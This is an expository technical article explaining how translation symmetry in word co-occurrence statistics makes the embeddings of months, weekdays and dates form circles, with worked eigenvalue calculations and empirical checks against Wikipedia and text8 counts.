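# Translation symmetry in word co-occurrence as a source of circular and sinusoidal embeddings

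## From word counts to the geometry of embeddings

A language model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers called the word's embedding. The numbers are coordinates, so each word is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The points for related words often form recognisable shapes. For example, the twelve months form a ring in calendar order, with December next to January, and the seven days of the week form another. These rings appear during training on ordinary text, without anyone building them into the model.

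Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the rings in two open-weight language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They studied activations, the vectors a model computes at each layer for each word, based on that word and the ones before it. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary directions that point in similar ways, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored each group for two-dimensional structure that does not split into separate one-dimensional parts. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 30, and the plots showed the days and months in order around a circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026),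 in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured the weekday ring in Llama-3.1-8B and found that neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, compared with about 51 degrees in a regular heptagon.

One might guess that models form rings because rings are handy for calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues also posed 144 questions of the type "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 143 right and GPT-2 got 10, although GPT-2 has the ring too. So skill at the sums is not a precondition for the ring. (Whether the more capable models do these sums with the ring is disputed: the interventions of Engels and colleagues suggest so, while *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports ordinary base-10 addition in Llama-3.1-8B.)

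Evidence from much simpler models suggests a different origin. Word embedding methods such as word2vec give each word one fixed vector and learn only from which words appear near which others. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, built such embeddings from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and found that the months lie on a circle, much like the one in Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. These embeddings have no layers and no context or questions to process, so their circle has to come from the co-occurrence counts, the only information the method uses.

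Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues propose that two months appear together in text at a rate that depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, and that this regularity forces the main patterns in the table of co-occurrence statistics to be sine and cosine waves over the year. An embedding that takes one coordinate from a cosine wave and another from the matching sine wave puts the months on a circle.

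### Counting which words appear together

Embeddings start from counts of how often pairs of words occur near each other in a large body of text. Two words are counted as a pair when one falls within the other's context window, a fixed number of words on either side. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues use a window of 16 words each way and give nearer words more weight. An adjacent word counts 16, the next one 15, and so on down to 1. On average this has the same effect as word2vec's practice of picking a random window length for each word, and they found that their results do not depend much on the choice.

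Dividing the weighted count for words i and j by the total for all pairs gives the co-occurrence probability P_ij. Adding up P_ij over every possible partner j gives P_i, the overall share of word i. If words fell into the text independently of one another, P_ij would equal P_i × P_j. The interesting quantity is the departure from that baseline, and there are two common ways to express it. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of observed over expected:

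PMI = log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

The normalized co-occurrence matrix M* instead takes the difference between observed and expected and divides it by their average:

M* = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ( ½ (P_ij + P_i P_j) )

Here is one entry worked out from invented counts. Suppose a text yields 10,000,000 pairs, with each pair recorded in both orders. "January" comes first in 20,000 of them and "February" in 15,000, so their shares are 0.002 and 0.0015. Chance alone would give 0.002 × 0.0015 × 10,000,000 = 30 pairs with January first and February second. Suppose the text has 90. Then M* = (90 − 30) / (½ × (90 + 30)) = 60/60 = 1, and PMI = log 3, about 1.10. With the expected count still at 30, other observed counts give these values:

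| Observed pairs | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −2 |
| 10 | −1.10 | −1 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 900 | 3.40 | 1.87 |

M* and PMI are nearly equal close to zero and diverge farther from it. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) gives the exact relation, M* = 2 tanh(PMI/2), so M* rises whenever PMI rises but stays between −2 and 2. This bound matters for rare pairs, because most pairs of words in a large vocabulary never co-occur and so have a PMI of minus infinity but an M* of −2.

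### Tables, patterns and coordinates

The embeddings of all V words form a matrix W with one row per word and d columns, one per dimension. The inner product of two embeddings, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. The table of inner products between all pairs is the Gram matrix, WWᵀ. It completely determines the shape of the set of points, since the squared distance between points a and b is a·a + b·b − 2a·b. Rotating the whole set changes the coordinates but not the Gram matrix.

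The other tool is the eigenvector. A vector here is a pattern over words, with one number for each word. Multiplying a symmetric table by a pattern gives each word a new number, which is the sum of all the old numbers, each weighted by the matching entry in that word's row. An eigenvector is a pattern that this multiplication only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue, λ. A symmetric table for n words has n eigenvectors at right angles to each other. Together they rebuild the table: entry (i, j) is the sum of λ × v(i) × v(j) over all eigenvectors v.

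Two words are enough to see this work. Take January and July, and suppose that M* is 0.5 for the pair and 1 for each month with itself. The pattern (1, 1) turns into (1.5, 1.5), so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.5. The pattern (1, −1) turns into (0.5, −0.5), so its eigenvalue is 0.5. Scale both patterns to length one, which makes their entries ±0.707, and then multiply each by the square root of its eigenvalue. Reading off the numbers word by word gives

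- January: (0.866, 0.5)
- July: (0.866, −0.5)

The inner product of these two vectors is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the inner product of each with itself is 1, so their Gram matrix is the table we started from. Factorizing a table means finding a W whose Gram matrix equals the table or comes as close to it as possible. Scaling the table's eigenvectors by the square roots of their eigenvalues gives such a W.

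January and July both have 0.866 as their first coordinate, so it doesn't distinguish them. Centering subtracts the set's average embedding from each member, which here leaves January at 0.5 and July at −0.5 along a single line. The first principal component is the direction in which the centered points spread out most, and each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. The coordinate of word i along component μ is v_μ(i) × √λ_μ, where λ_μ is the μ-th largest eigenvalue of the centered Gram matrix and v_μ is the corresponding eigenvector. Papers that show the months on a circle usually plot the first two of these coordinates.

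Engels and colleagues found rings in GPT-2 that show up best in the second and third principal components, rather than the first two, because the first follows the intensity of the activation. They suggest thinking of the full shape as a cone.

### Why training factorizes the table

Word2vec goes through a text and adjusts the word vectors a little at a time, without explicitly computing eigenvectors. When two words appear in the same window, it raises the inner product of their vectors. For each observed pair, it also draws k words at random and lowers the inner products of their vectors with the first word's vector, since otherwise all the vectors would end up pointing the same way.

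Consider a single pair of words with inner product x. Upward adjustments arrive in proportion to P_ij and have strength 1/(1 + eˣ), which fades as x grows. Downward adjustments arrive in proportion to k P_i P_j and have strength 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The two balance when eˣ = P_ij / (k P_i P_j), or in other words when

x = PMI − log k

*Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed that skip-gram with negative sampling, a method usually treated as a small neural network, implicitly factorizes a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) values shifted by a constant. Linguists had already been using PMI for decades.

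Levy and Goldberg point out that the argument assumes each inner product can take its own best value, which requires the vectors to have enough dimensions. In practice they never do. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million distinct pairs, while 200-dimensional embeddings for it contain 2 million numbers. The trained embeddings must therefore be a compromise between the pairs' best values, and the 2014 result does not determine which compromise.

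The compromise that minimizes total squared error against the PMI table produces embeddings that do much worse than word2vec's on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what". In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) report that embeddings fitted to PMI on 2 billion words of Wikipedia solved 8.4% of the analogies, against 68.0% for word2vec. The PMI fit does badly because pairs that rarely or never occur together have hugely negative entries, which dominate the squared error, so the embeddings mostly fit those entries.

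Karkada, Simon and colleagues reverse the order of the steps. They first simplify what word2vec minimizes, and only then solve the problem with the limit on dimensions in place. The simplification is a Taylor expansion for small inner products. Up to constants, one pair of words then contributes

P_ij (x²/4 − x) + P_i P_j (x²/4 + x)

Completing the square turns this into

¼ (P_ij + P_i P_j) (x − M*)² + a constant

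The unusual denominator in the definition of M* comes from this step, because M* is the value of x that minimizes the simplified objective.

One obstacle remains, the factor P_ij + P_i P_j in front, which makes errors on common pairs count for more. With unequal weights like these there is in general no known formula for the best fit. Karkada, Simon and colleagues therefore reweight the pairs so that the factor is the same for all. This reduces the influence of words like "the" and "and", and word2vec already does something similar when it randomly skips very frequent words. The objective is now the plain sum of squared differences between WWᵀ and M*, and a standard theorem of linear algebra gives the solution: keep the d eigenvectors of M* with the largest eigenvalues and drop the rest. Component μ of the embedding of word i is

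W_iμ = v_μ(i) × √λ_μ

up to a rotation of the whole set, which does not affect its shape. In the January and July example, a limit of one dimension would keep the pattern (1, 1) and lose the difference between the months.

The theorem is exact for the simplified training but only approximate for word2vec, so its value depends on how close the two are. They appear to be close. Embeddings trained on the simplified objective solved 65.1% of the analogies, and embeddings computed directly from the eigenvectors of M*, without training, solved 66.3%. The best earlier shortcut, which sets all negative PMI values to zero before factorizing, reached 50.6%. The principal components also largely match, and in both word2vec and the simplified model the first three correspond to biography, government and geography, which are large subjects on Wikipedia.

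A smaller problem is that a Gram matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues, but Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues find that roughly half the eigenvalues of M* are negative on Wikipedia. The real word2vec avoids this problem because it uses two vectors per word, one for when it is the central word and one for when it is a neighbour. For that version, with conveniently chosen starting values, they derive the same formula with the absolute value |λ_μ| under the square root. They usually ignore the distinction when making predictions, so they typically get the relative sizes of the components right but the overall scale wrong.

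No such theorem exists for large language models, because their activations change with context and they learn from much more than pairs of words. The evidence that the same account applies to them is a match between predicted and observed shapes, which is weaker than a proof.

Word embeddings are trained on the whole vocabulary, but the Gram matrix of the twelve month embeddings is just the block of M* whose rows and columns are months, provided the embeddings have enough dimensions to reproduce M* in full and negative eigenvalues are set aside. Storan and colleagues work directly from that block. They count months in text8, a 17-million-word extract from Wikipedia, center the 12-by-12 table, and compute its eigenvectors, which place the months on a circle.

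## Why dependence on cyclic distance puts concepts on circles

The circle that Storan and colleagues obtained from their 12-by-12 table depends very little on months or English. If the entries of a table depend only on distance around a ring, its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves, whatever the entries' values. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues state the consequence for word embeddings as Proposition 1. The proof is a few lines long and shows which properties of the circle follow from symmetry alone and which depend on the text.

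### A table built from a few numbers

Place n concepts at equal steps around a ring and number them from 0 to n − 1. The distance between two of them is the number of steps along the shorter way round, so December and January are 1 apart and January and July are 6 apart. Translation symmetry is the assumption that

M*_ab = C(distance from a to b)

where the function C is the kernel. Twelve months form 78 pairs, counting each month with itself, but only seven distances occur (0 to 6), so the assumption cuts 78 numbers down to seven.

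Karkada and colleagues assume this symmetry for the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence, P_ab / (P_a P_b). M* depends only on this ratio, so it has the same symmetry. The months can still differ in frequency. For example, one month can appear twice as often as another, as long as it also co-occurs twice as often with every other month.

The four seasons are a small enough ring to write out in full:

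| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | C(0) | C(1) | C(2) | C(1) |
| Summer | C(1) | C(0) | C(1) | C(2) |
| Autumn | C(2) | C(1) | C(0) | C(1) |
| Winter | C(1) | C(2) | C(1) | C(0) |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. A matrix with this property is called circulant, and any one of its rows determines all the others.

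Now take some invented values, C(0) = 1, C(1) = 0.5 and C(2) = 0.2, and multiply the table by four patterns:

- (1, 1, 1, 1) grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2
- (1, 0, −1, 0) shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- (0, 1, 0, −1) also shrinks by a factor of 0.8
- (1, −1, 1, −1) shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2

All four patterns are eigenvectors. The second and third are a cosine and a sine sampled at quarter turns. Scaling both to length one and multiplying by √0.8 puts spring at (0.63, 0), summer at (0, 0.63), autumn at (−0.63, 0) and winter at (0, −0.63). These points are the corners of a square, with the seasons in order around it. Other values of C would change the four factors and the size of the square, but not the patterns.

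### Why the eigenvectors are waves

For a ring of any size, the proof is easiest with complex exponentials. The number e^{iθ} = cos θ + i sin θ, where i is the square root of −1, is the point at angle θ on a circle of radius 1. Multiplying two such numbers adds their angles, so e^{iα} × e^{iβ} = e^{i(α+β)}.

Consider the pattern that has the value e^{2πikb/n} at concept b, for some whole number k. This is a Fourier mode with wavenumber k, and it completes k full cycles on its way around the ring. After multiplication by the table, the new value at concept a is

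Σ_b C(b − a) e^{2πikb/n}

where b runs over the whole ring and differences wrap around. Write b as a + d, so that d is the number of steps from a to b. As b visits each concept once, d takes each value from 0 to n − 1 once, and this holds for every starting point a. The sum therefore becomes

Σ_d C(d) e^{2πik(a+d)/n} = e^{2πika/n} × Σ_d C(d) e^{2πikd/n}

The first factor is the old value at a. The second doesn't contain a, so it is the same for every concept. Multiplying the pattern by the table therefore only rescales it, and the second factor is the eigenvalue.

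The eigenvalue looks complex but is real. Going d steps one way around the ring leads to the same place as going n − d steps the other way, so C(d) = C(n − d). In other words, C is an even function. The imaginary parts of the terms for d and n − d cancel, which leaves

λ_k = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/n)

This is the discrete Fourier transform of the kernel, which measures how closely C resembles a wave with k cycles. The values k = 0 to n − 1 give n orthogonal eigenvectors, the most that a table for n concepts can have.

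A second argument shows more clearly why the patterns don't depend on C. *Discovering Transforms* (Bamieh, 2018) starts from the shift, the operation that moves every number one place around the ring. Suppose that shifting a pattern just multiplies it by some number ρ. After n shifts the pattern is back where it started, so ρⁿ = 1. This equation has exactly n solutions, evenly spaced around the unit circle, and each determines one pattern up to scale. A circulant table commutes with the shift, meaning that the order of shifting and multiplying by the table doesn't matter. So if the shift multiplies a pattern v by ρ, it also multiplies the table's output for v by ρ. Only multiples of v have this property, so the output must be a multiple of v. All circulant tables of a given size therefore share one set of eigenvectors, and the text can affect only the eigenvalues.

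### From waves to circles

Embeddings consist of real numbers, so the complex patterns have to combine into real ones. The patterns for k and n − k have the same eigenvalue, because cos(2π(n − k)d/n) = cos(2πkd/n). They are also complex conjugates, with the same real part and opposite imaginary parts. Adding them gives a cosine wave, and subtracting them gives a sine wave. Both waves are eigenvectors with eigenvalue λ_k, so they form a degenerate pair.

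Scaling each wave to length one introduces a factor of √(2/n), and factorizing the table multiplies it by √λ_k. Concept a then has the two coordinates

√(2λ_k/n) × ( cos(2πka/n), sin(2πka/n) )

Since cos² + sin² = 1, every concept is at the same distance from the centre, √(2λ_k/n), so the points lie on a circle. Each step along the ring adds 360k/n degrees to the angle. If the two eigenvalues differed, the points would lie on an ellipse.

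Rotating the sine and cosine within the plane they span gives an equally good pair of eigenvectors, so the theory does not determine where on the circle January lies. Storan and colleagues therefore rotate each predicted circle to its best fit before comparing it with the data.

The full embedding contains one such circle for each k, each in a plane at right angles to the others. For twelve months, the k = 1 circle has the months in calendar order, 30 degrees apart. On the k = 2 circle, the months go round twice a year, so January and July coincide, as do February and August. The k = 3 circle has only four distinct points, and the k = 4 circle only three. On the k = 5 circle, all twelve points are distinct again, but consecutive months are 150 degrees apart, so the points are not in calendar order.

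The k = 0 pattern is constant, and it is an eigenvector because every row of a circulant table has the same sum. Every other wave sums to zero around the ring. The average embedding is therefore zero in every coordinate except k = 0, so centering removes that coordinate and leaves the rest unchanged. For most other tables, centering changes the eigenvectors, which then have to be recomputed. Adding a constant to C at every distance changes only the k = 0 eigenvalue, so it has no effect on the centered embeddings. Changing only C(0), the co-occurrence of a month with itself, shifts every eigenvalue by the same amount.

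When n is even, the wave at k = n/2 has no partner. Its cosine alternates between +1 and −1 from one concept to the next, and the matching sine is zero at every concept. This mode contributes a single coordinate of ±√(λ/n), so it gives a line instead of a circle. The twelve months thus have a constant mode, five circles and one alternating mode. Storan and colleagues observe that the alternating mode tends to matter little in natural data. The seven weekdays have a constant mode and three circles, with no alternating mode because seven is odd. Since seven is prime, all seven days are distinct on each circle.

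The theorem concerns n points, so any curve drawn through them is an interpolation. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a small change to an early activation of Llama-3.1-8B affects a later layer. The effect was smallest near the seven weekdays and larger between them, which suggests seven separate states rather than a continuum.

### Twelve months worked through

Suppose that the kernel halves with every month of separation, so that C(d) is roughly q^d with q = 0.5. On a ring this needs a correction. April comes three months after one January and nine months before the next, and a text that mentions both months may mean either. Karkada and colleagues therefore wrap the exponential around the ring and add up the contributions from every year:

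C(d) = Σ_m q^|d + 12m|, with m running over all whole numbers, positive and negative

At distances 0 to 6 this gives 1.00, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.03. The correction is largest at distance 6, where the previous and next July contribute equally, doubling the value.

Wrapping also simplifies the eigenvalues. The cosine repeats every twelve steps, so the double sum over d and m turns into one sum over all whole numbers r:

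λ_k = 1 + 2 Σ_r q^r cos(2πkr/12), with r = 1, 2, 3, …

The sum is the real part of a geometric series, and adding it up gives

λ_k = (1 − q²) / (1 − 2q cos(2πk/12) + q²)

With q = 0.5 the numerator is 0.75 and the denominator is 1.25 minus the cosine of 30k degrees. For k = 1 the denominator is 1.25 − 0.866 = 0.384, so λ_1 = 1.95. The others follow in the same way:

| k | Angle between consecutive months | λ_k | Radius | Share of centered variance |
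|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 1.95 | 0.57 | 43% |
| 2 | 60° | 1.00 | 0.41 | 22% |
| 3 | 90° | 0.60 | 0.32 | 13% |
| 4 | 120° | 0.43 | 0.27 | 10% |
| 5 | 150° | 0.35 | 0.24 | 8% |
| 6 | alternating | 0.33 | ±0.17 | 4% |

The constant mode has the largest eigenvalue, 3.00, but centering removes it. The other eigenvalues add up to 9.01, counting each of the first five twice because it belongs to both a sine and a cosine. The basic circle contributes twice about 1.95, or 3.91, which is about 43% of this total.

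So the familiar two-dimensional plot of the months shows less than half of the variance in this example. The share is larger when the kernel falls more slowly with distance. It rises from 26% for q = 0.2 to 59% for q = 0.8, and approaches 63% as q approaches 1.

The harmonics, the waves with k above 1, matter most for the distances between nearby months. The squared distance between two months d steps apart is 2C(0) − 2C(d), which is 1.00 for neighbours and 1.94 for opposite months. The basic circle contributes 1.30 of the 1.94 between January and July, so it provides most of the separation between winter and summer. It contributes only 0.09 of the 1.00 between January and February, and the harmonics contribute the other 0.91.

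Karkada and colleagues present this calculation as Corollary 2, with different constants. They place L concepts at positions from −1 to 1 and describe the decay by a length σ, which corresponds to q = e^{−2/(σL)}. Their formula also carries an extra factor of 2/L, which rescales every circle equally and leaves the shape alone. (The values in the table are eigenvalues of the 12-by-12 matrix itself.) Their version is useful for rings with many closely spaced members, such as the 365 days of the year. As L grows, the radii become proportional to

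√( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²k²) )

For large k the eigenvalues fall as 1/k², so the finer ripples are weak but never quite vanish.

### Why the ring bends into a saddle

In three dimensions, the months form a ring that bends up on two opposite sides and down on the other two, a shape researchers have named after Pringles crisps. Karkada and colleagues attribute this shape directly to the second harmonic pair.

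In the example above, the first two principal components come from the k = 1 circle, and the third comes from the k = 2 pair because λ_2 is the next-largest eigenvalue. Writing r₁ and r₂ for the two radii, a month at angle θ has the coordinates

x = r₁ cos θ, y = r₁ sin θ, z = r₂ cos 2θ

The identity cos 2θ = cos²θ − sin²θ turns the third coordinate into

z = (r₂/r₁²) × (x² − y²)

which is the equation of a saddle. With the radii from the table, January and July sit at a height of +0.41 and April and October at −0.41. The rim rises and falls twice a year.

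The third and fourth components have equal eigenvalues, so software may return any mixture of the two. Choosing a different mixture only turns the saddle about its vertical axis. Using the fourth component in place of the third, for example, turns it by 45 degrees. If k = 3 had the second-largest eigenvalue instead, the rim would rise and fall three times.

From the side, the saddle looks like a parabola, because substituting r₁² − x² for y² makes z depend only on x². More generally, Karkada and colleagues point out that any two coordinates plotted against each other trace a Lissajous curve, the figure that two sine waves produce on an oscilloscope.

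### Spacing and the number of dimensions

Replacing b with a + d in the proof requires equal spacing, so that every concept has the same set of distances to the others. This condition fails if the gaps are uneven or a concept is missing. Without May, for example, April's nearest later neighbour is two months away, while January's is one month away. For unevenly spaced concepts, Karkada and colleagues have no formula and compute the eigenvectors numerically, though they still expect the leading ones to vary slowly from one concept to the next.

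Proposition 1 also requires at least as many embedding dimensions as M* has nonzero eigenvalues. The table of Karkada and colleagues covers 25,000 words, so this could mean up to 25,000 dimensions, far more than word embeddings normally have. With fewer, the proof no longer guarantees that the months' block comes through intact. (In practice the ring survives at 1,000 dimensions, because many other words also vary with the season.)

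In some other models, extra dimensions destroy the circle. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained autoencoders, which compress an input into m numbers and then reconstruct it. Their artificial data had twelve features with a cyclic pattern of covariances. When m was small, the linear autoencoder arranged the features in a circle. At m = 12, it could reconstruct everything perfectly, its weights approached the identity matrix, and the circle disappeared. An autoencoder with a ReLU, which sets negative outputs to zero, lost the circle at a smaller m and placed the features in opposite pairs from m = 6 to m = 10.

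The two methods weight the waves differently. An optimal linear autoencoder keeps the m leading principal components and weights them equally. Once it keeps all twelve, every feature is at right angles to every other and the cyclic order is lost. Factorizing M* instead weights each wave by √λ_k, so further dimensions only add harmonics smaller than the basic circle.

### What happens to negative eigenvalues

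The radius of each circle contains √λ_k, which is not a real number if λ_k is negative. The wrapped exponential kernel has no negative eigenvalues, because the numerator and denominator of its formula are always positive. Kernels with a sharper edge can have negative eigenvalues. For example, if C is 1 for a month with itself and with its neighbours, and 0 for all other pairs, then λ_k = 1 + 2 cos(30k°), which is −0.73 for k = 5 and −1 for k = 6.

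The outcome depends on whether each word has one vector or two. For example, if C(1) for the seasons rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while C(0) stays at 1 and C(2) at 0.2, the eigenvalue of the basic circle stays at 0.8, but that of the alternating mode becomes 1 − 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.4.

Embeddings with one vector per word cannot reproduce a negative eigenvalue, so the closest fit omits the alternating mode and the centered seasons form a flat square.

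With two vectors per word, training fits the product WW′ᵀ, where W holds the word vectors and W′ the context vectors, so either W or W′ can carry the minus sign. Each season's word vector has a coordinate of +0.32 or −0.32 along the alternating pattern, and its context vector has the same number with the opposite sign. The co-occurrence table is the same as before, but the square is no longer flat, because spring and autumn move up and summer and winter move down.

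The second shape also depends on how training starts. One can multiply W by any invertible matrix and undo the change in W′ without affecting their product, so the product alone does not determine the geometry of the word vectors. Karkada and colleagues remove this freedom by starting from a random W and making W′ a rotated copy of it. Idealized training, in infinitely small steps, then preserves the equality WᵀW = W′ᵀW′ and splits every mode equally between the two matrices. The Gram matrix of the word vectors is then |M*|, the table with the same eigenvectors as M* and the absolute values of its eigenvalues.

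The theorem's original assumption (Assumption 3.1 in Karkada et al.) requires M* to have no negative eigenvalues, but M* for real text has some. The geometry of the months then depends on their block of |M*|, and taking the absolute value involves the whole vocabulary. The months' entries in |M*| therefore may not depend only on distance, even if their entries in M* do.

Their replacement, Assumption B.1, splits the table as M* = M⁺ − M⁻. M⁺ contains the modes with positive eigenvalues, and M⁻ contains the negative ones with their signs reversed. It assumes that the months' entries in both parts depend only on distance, with kernels C⁺ and C⁻. The embeddings then factorize C⁺ + C⁻, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The months' blocks of M⁺ and M⁻ have no negative eigenvalues because the full tables have none. If M⁻ is zero, the assumption reduces to the original one.

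In practice, counting month pairs in a text gives only the difference C⁺ − C⁻. Computing the sum C⁺ + C⁻ requires the eigenvectors of the full 25,000-word table. Karkada and colleagues mostly use the difference instead, and Storan and colleagues keep only the positive eigenvalues of the months' own table.

### Which circle comes first

Which circle is largest depends on how C changes with distance, which symmetry alone does not determine. If C falls steadily with distance, the slowest wave, k = 1, has the largest eigenvalue after the constant mode, because it stays positive over nearby concepts, where C is large, and turns negative only over distant ones, where C is small.

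Suppose instead that, among twelve concepts, those five steps apart co-occur most strongly, with C(0) = 1, C(5) = 0.5 and zero at all other distances. Then λ_k = 1 + cos(150k°), which is 0.13 for k = 1 and 1.87 for k = 5. The leading circle therefore has k = 5 and advances by 150 degrees per step. Five steps add up to 750 degrees, or two full turns and 30 degrees, so concepts five steps apart become neighbours. The points still form a perfect circle, but in the order 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1 and so on. Storan and colleagues found this pattern in the chords of Bach's chorales, where the leading circle is the circle of fifths.

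Translation symmetry therefore produces the circles, and the most visible one follows calendar order because the kernel decreases with distance.

### Older forms of the result

Researchers in signal processing knew this argument long before anyone applied it to word embeddings. They call a signal stationary if the correlation between two positions depends only on the displacement between them. In *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014) computed the principal components of 400,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels from natural images and obtained products of sine waves. They attribute the waves to the sampling. A patch can come from anywhere in a larger image, so its statistics cannot depend on absolute position. A hand-drawn picture of a tiger gave much the same waves, which supports their view that the structure of natural images does not cause them. They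 credit the observation to earlier authors, including Pearl (1973) and Field (1987).

The result is exact for a ring of twelve months but only approximate for image patches. The proof requires every position to have the same surroundings, which is true of an infinite signal or a closed ring but not of a patch, because a patch has edges. Mairal and colleagues caution that the quality of the approximation at finite size is hard to assess.

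In a closer precursor, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) analysed deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, as they learned to predict the features of a set of items. The features came from a graph, and items closer together on it were more likely to share them. A ring-shaped graph produced a circulant covariance matrix, and the network learned Fourier modes ordered from the lowest frequency to the highest. The paper's equations also show that a deep network learns the strongest modes first, so the basic circle should form before the ripples.

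In that study, the ring was built into the data. Ordinary text isn't constructed this way, so the theorem applies to language only to the extent that the co-occurrence counts for months depend on calendar distance and little else.

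## How closely the months in real text follow the prediction

Karkada and colleagues counted months in a complete copy of English Wikipedia and judged mostly from plots how well the counts matched the theorem's prediction. Storan and colleagues used a much smaller extract and scored the match numerically. In both cases, calendar distance explains most of the pattern but not all of it.

### The month table from Wikipedia

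Karkada and colleagues started from the November 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. They put everything in lower case, replaced punctuation with spaces and dropped articles shorter than 200 words, which left 3.37 million articles. They kept only the 25,000 most frequent words, which include all twelve months, and deleted the rest. (Leaving a gap in place of each deleted word made no practical difference.)

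They computed M* for the whole vocabulary from the remaining 2.72 billion words, using the weighted 16-word window, and extracted the 12-by-12 block for the months. The measured block has the diagonal stripes of a circulant table.

Karkada and colleagues also averaged the entries at each distance and plotted the averages with bars of one standard deviation. The bar at distance 1 shows how much the twelve neighbouring pairs, from January–February round to December–January, differ among themselves. The averages follow a wrapped exponential closely, except at distance 0. The theorem needs only the stripes, but the exponential, an additional property of the text, lets them predict the relative sizes of the circles from a simple formula.

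The diagonal of the table (distance 0) records how often a month appears near another mention of itself. There is no strong reason to expect these entries to lie on the same curve as the rest, since repeating a month differs from naming two months together. If all twelve entries differ from the curve by the same amount κ, the table is still circulant, so its eigenvectors are the same waves and every eigenvalue shifts by κ. Karkada and colleagues conclude that the mismatch changes neither the order of the modes nor the gaps between eigenvalues.

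A diagonal mismatch that is the same for every month changes the relative sizes of the circles. In the earlier example with q = 0.5, the k = 2 circle has 72% of the radius of the basic circle, and adding κ = 0.5 to the diagonal would raise this to 78%. If the mismatch differed from month to month, the table would no longer be circulant, and the eigenvectors would also change somewhat.

Karkada and colleagues fit the kernel to the months' block of M* instead of |M*|, so the predictions also get the absolute size of the circles wrong, though the relative sizes seem correct. Their plots of the months' blocks of |M*|, M⁺ and M⁻ also show stripes, which directly supports the weaker assumption that both parts of the table depend only on distance.

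### Calendar dates as single words

Twelve points sample a wave coarsely, especially at the higher harmonics, so Karkada and colleagues repeated the analysis with the dates of the year. They reprocessed the corpus so that a phrase such as "January 1" counts as one word, which gives 365 words. A ring of 365 points has a constant mode and 182 circles, and consecutive dates should be just under one degree apart on the basic circle.

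Plotting one principal component against another is a convenient way to check the prediction. For example, a k = 1 sine plotted against a k = 2 sine gives a figure of eight. The 365 dates trace such Lissajous curves, and Karkada and colleagues report that Corollary 2 predicts their amplitudes, phases and frequencies. They support this with a plot but no numerical score, so the size of the remaining errors is hard to judge.

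Even so, the dates add evidence that the months can't. The counting procedure doesn't use spelling or the calendar, so it treats "January 30" and "January 31" as unrelated symbols, just as it does "January 31" and "February 1". If only writers' choice of month name mattered, the dates would form twelve clumps. A smooth curve through the whole year has to come from which individual dates occur near each other.

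### Scoring the match on text8

Storan and colleagues used the same window and weights on text8, which is roughly 1/160 the size of the larger corpus. After they filtered out most uses of "may" as a verb, each month had between 2,771 and 3,650 mentions. At 3,000 mentions each, two given months would appear within 16 words of each other by chance only about 17 times, so the individual entries in this table are likely to be noisy.

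Their first score measures how well distance alone accounts for the table. They replace each entry with the average of all entries at the same distance and ask how much of the variance survives:

R² = 1 − (squared deviations from the distance averages) / (squared deviations from the overall average)

A perfectly circulant table scores 1. The months score 0.87, so seven numbers reproduce 87% of the variance among the 78 distinct entries. Sorting the entries into seven groups at random would typically give about 0.08. The remaining 13% combines sampling noise with real differences between pairs at the same distance, which this score can't separate. Storan and colleagues' formula includes the diagonal, so part of the 0.87 may reflect only the difference between a month paired with itself and a month paired with another.

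The second score, purity, concerns the shape of each eigenvector. Any centered pattern over the twelve months is a sum of waves with k from 1 to 6. When the pattern has length one, the squared lengths of these pieces add up to 1, and purity is the share of the largest piece. A perfect sine or cosine wave has a purity of 1, while a random pattern puts about 0.17 into any given pair of waves. The four leading eigenvectors score as follows:

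| Principal component | Eigenvalue | Largest wave | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.17 | k = 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.59 | k = 1 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.88 | k = 2 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.76 | k = 2 | 0.88 |

The waves appear in the predicted order, slowest first. Their eigenvalues come in recognisable pairs, but the two values in each pair are unequal, which makes the rings slightly elliptical. In the k = 1 plane, the median step from one month to the next is 31 degrees, compared with a predicted 30. In the k = 2 plane, it is 66 degrees, compared with a predicted 60.

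The two pairs of measured eigenvalues average 1.88 and 0.82, close to the 1.95 and 1.00 in the worked example, where q was an arbitrary 0.5. Ignoring any mismatch on the diagonal, a wrapped exponential with q of about 0.58 would give the measured ratio between the pairs. At that q, the excess co-occurrence falls by about two fifths with each month of separation.

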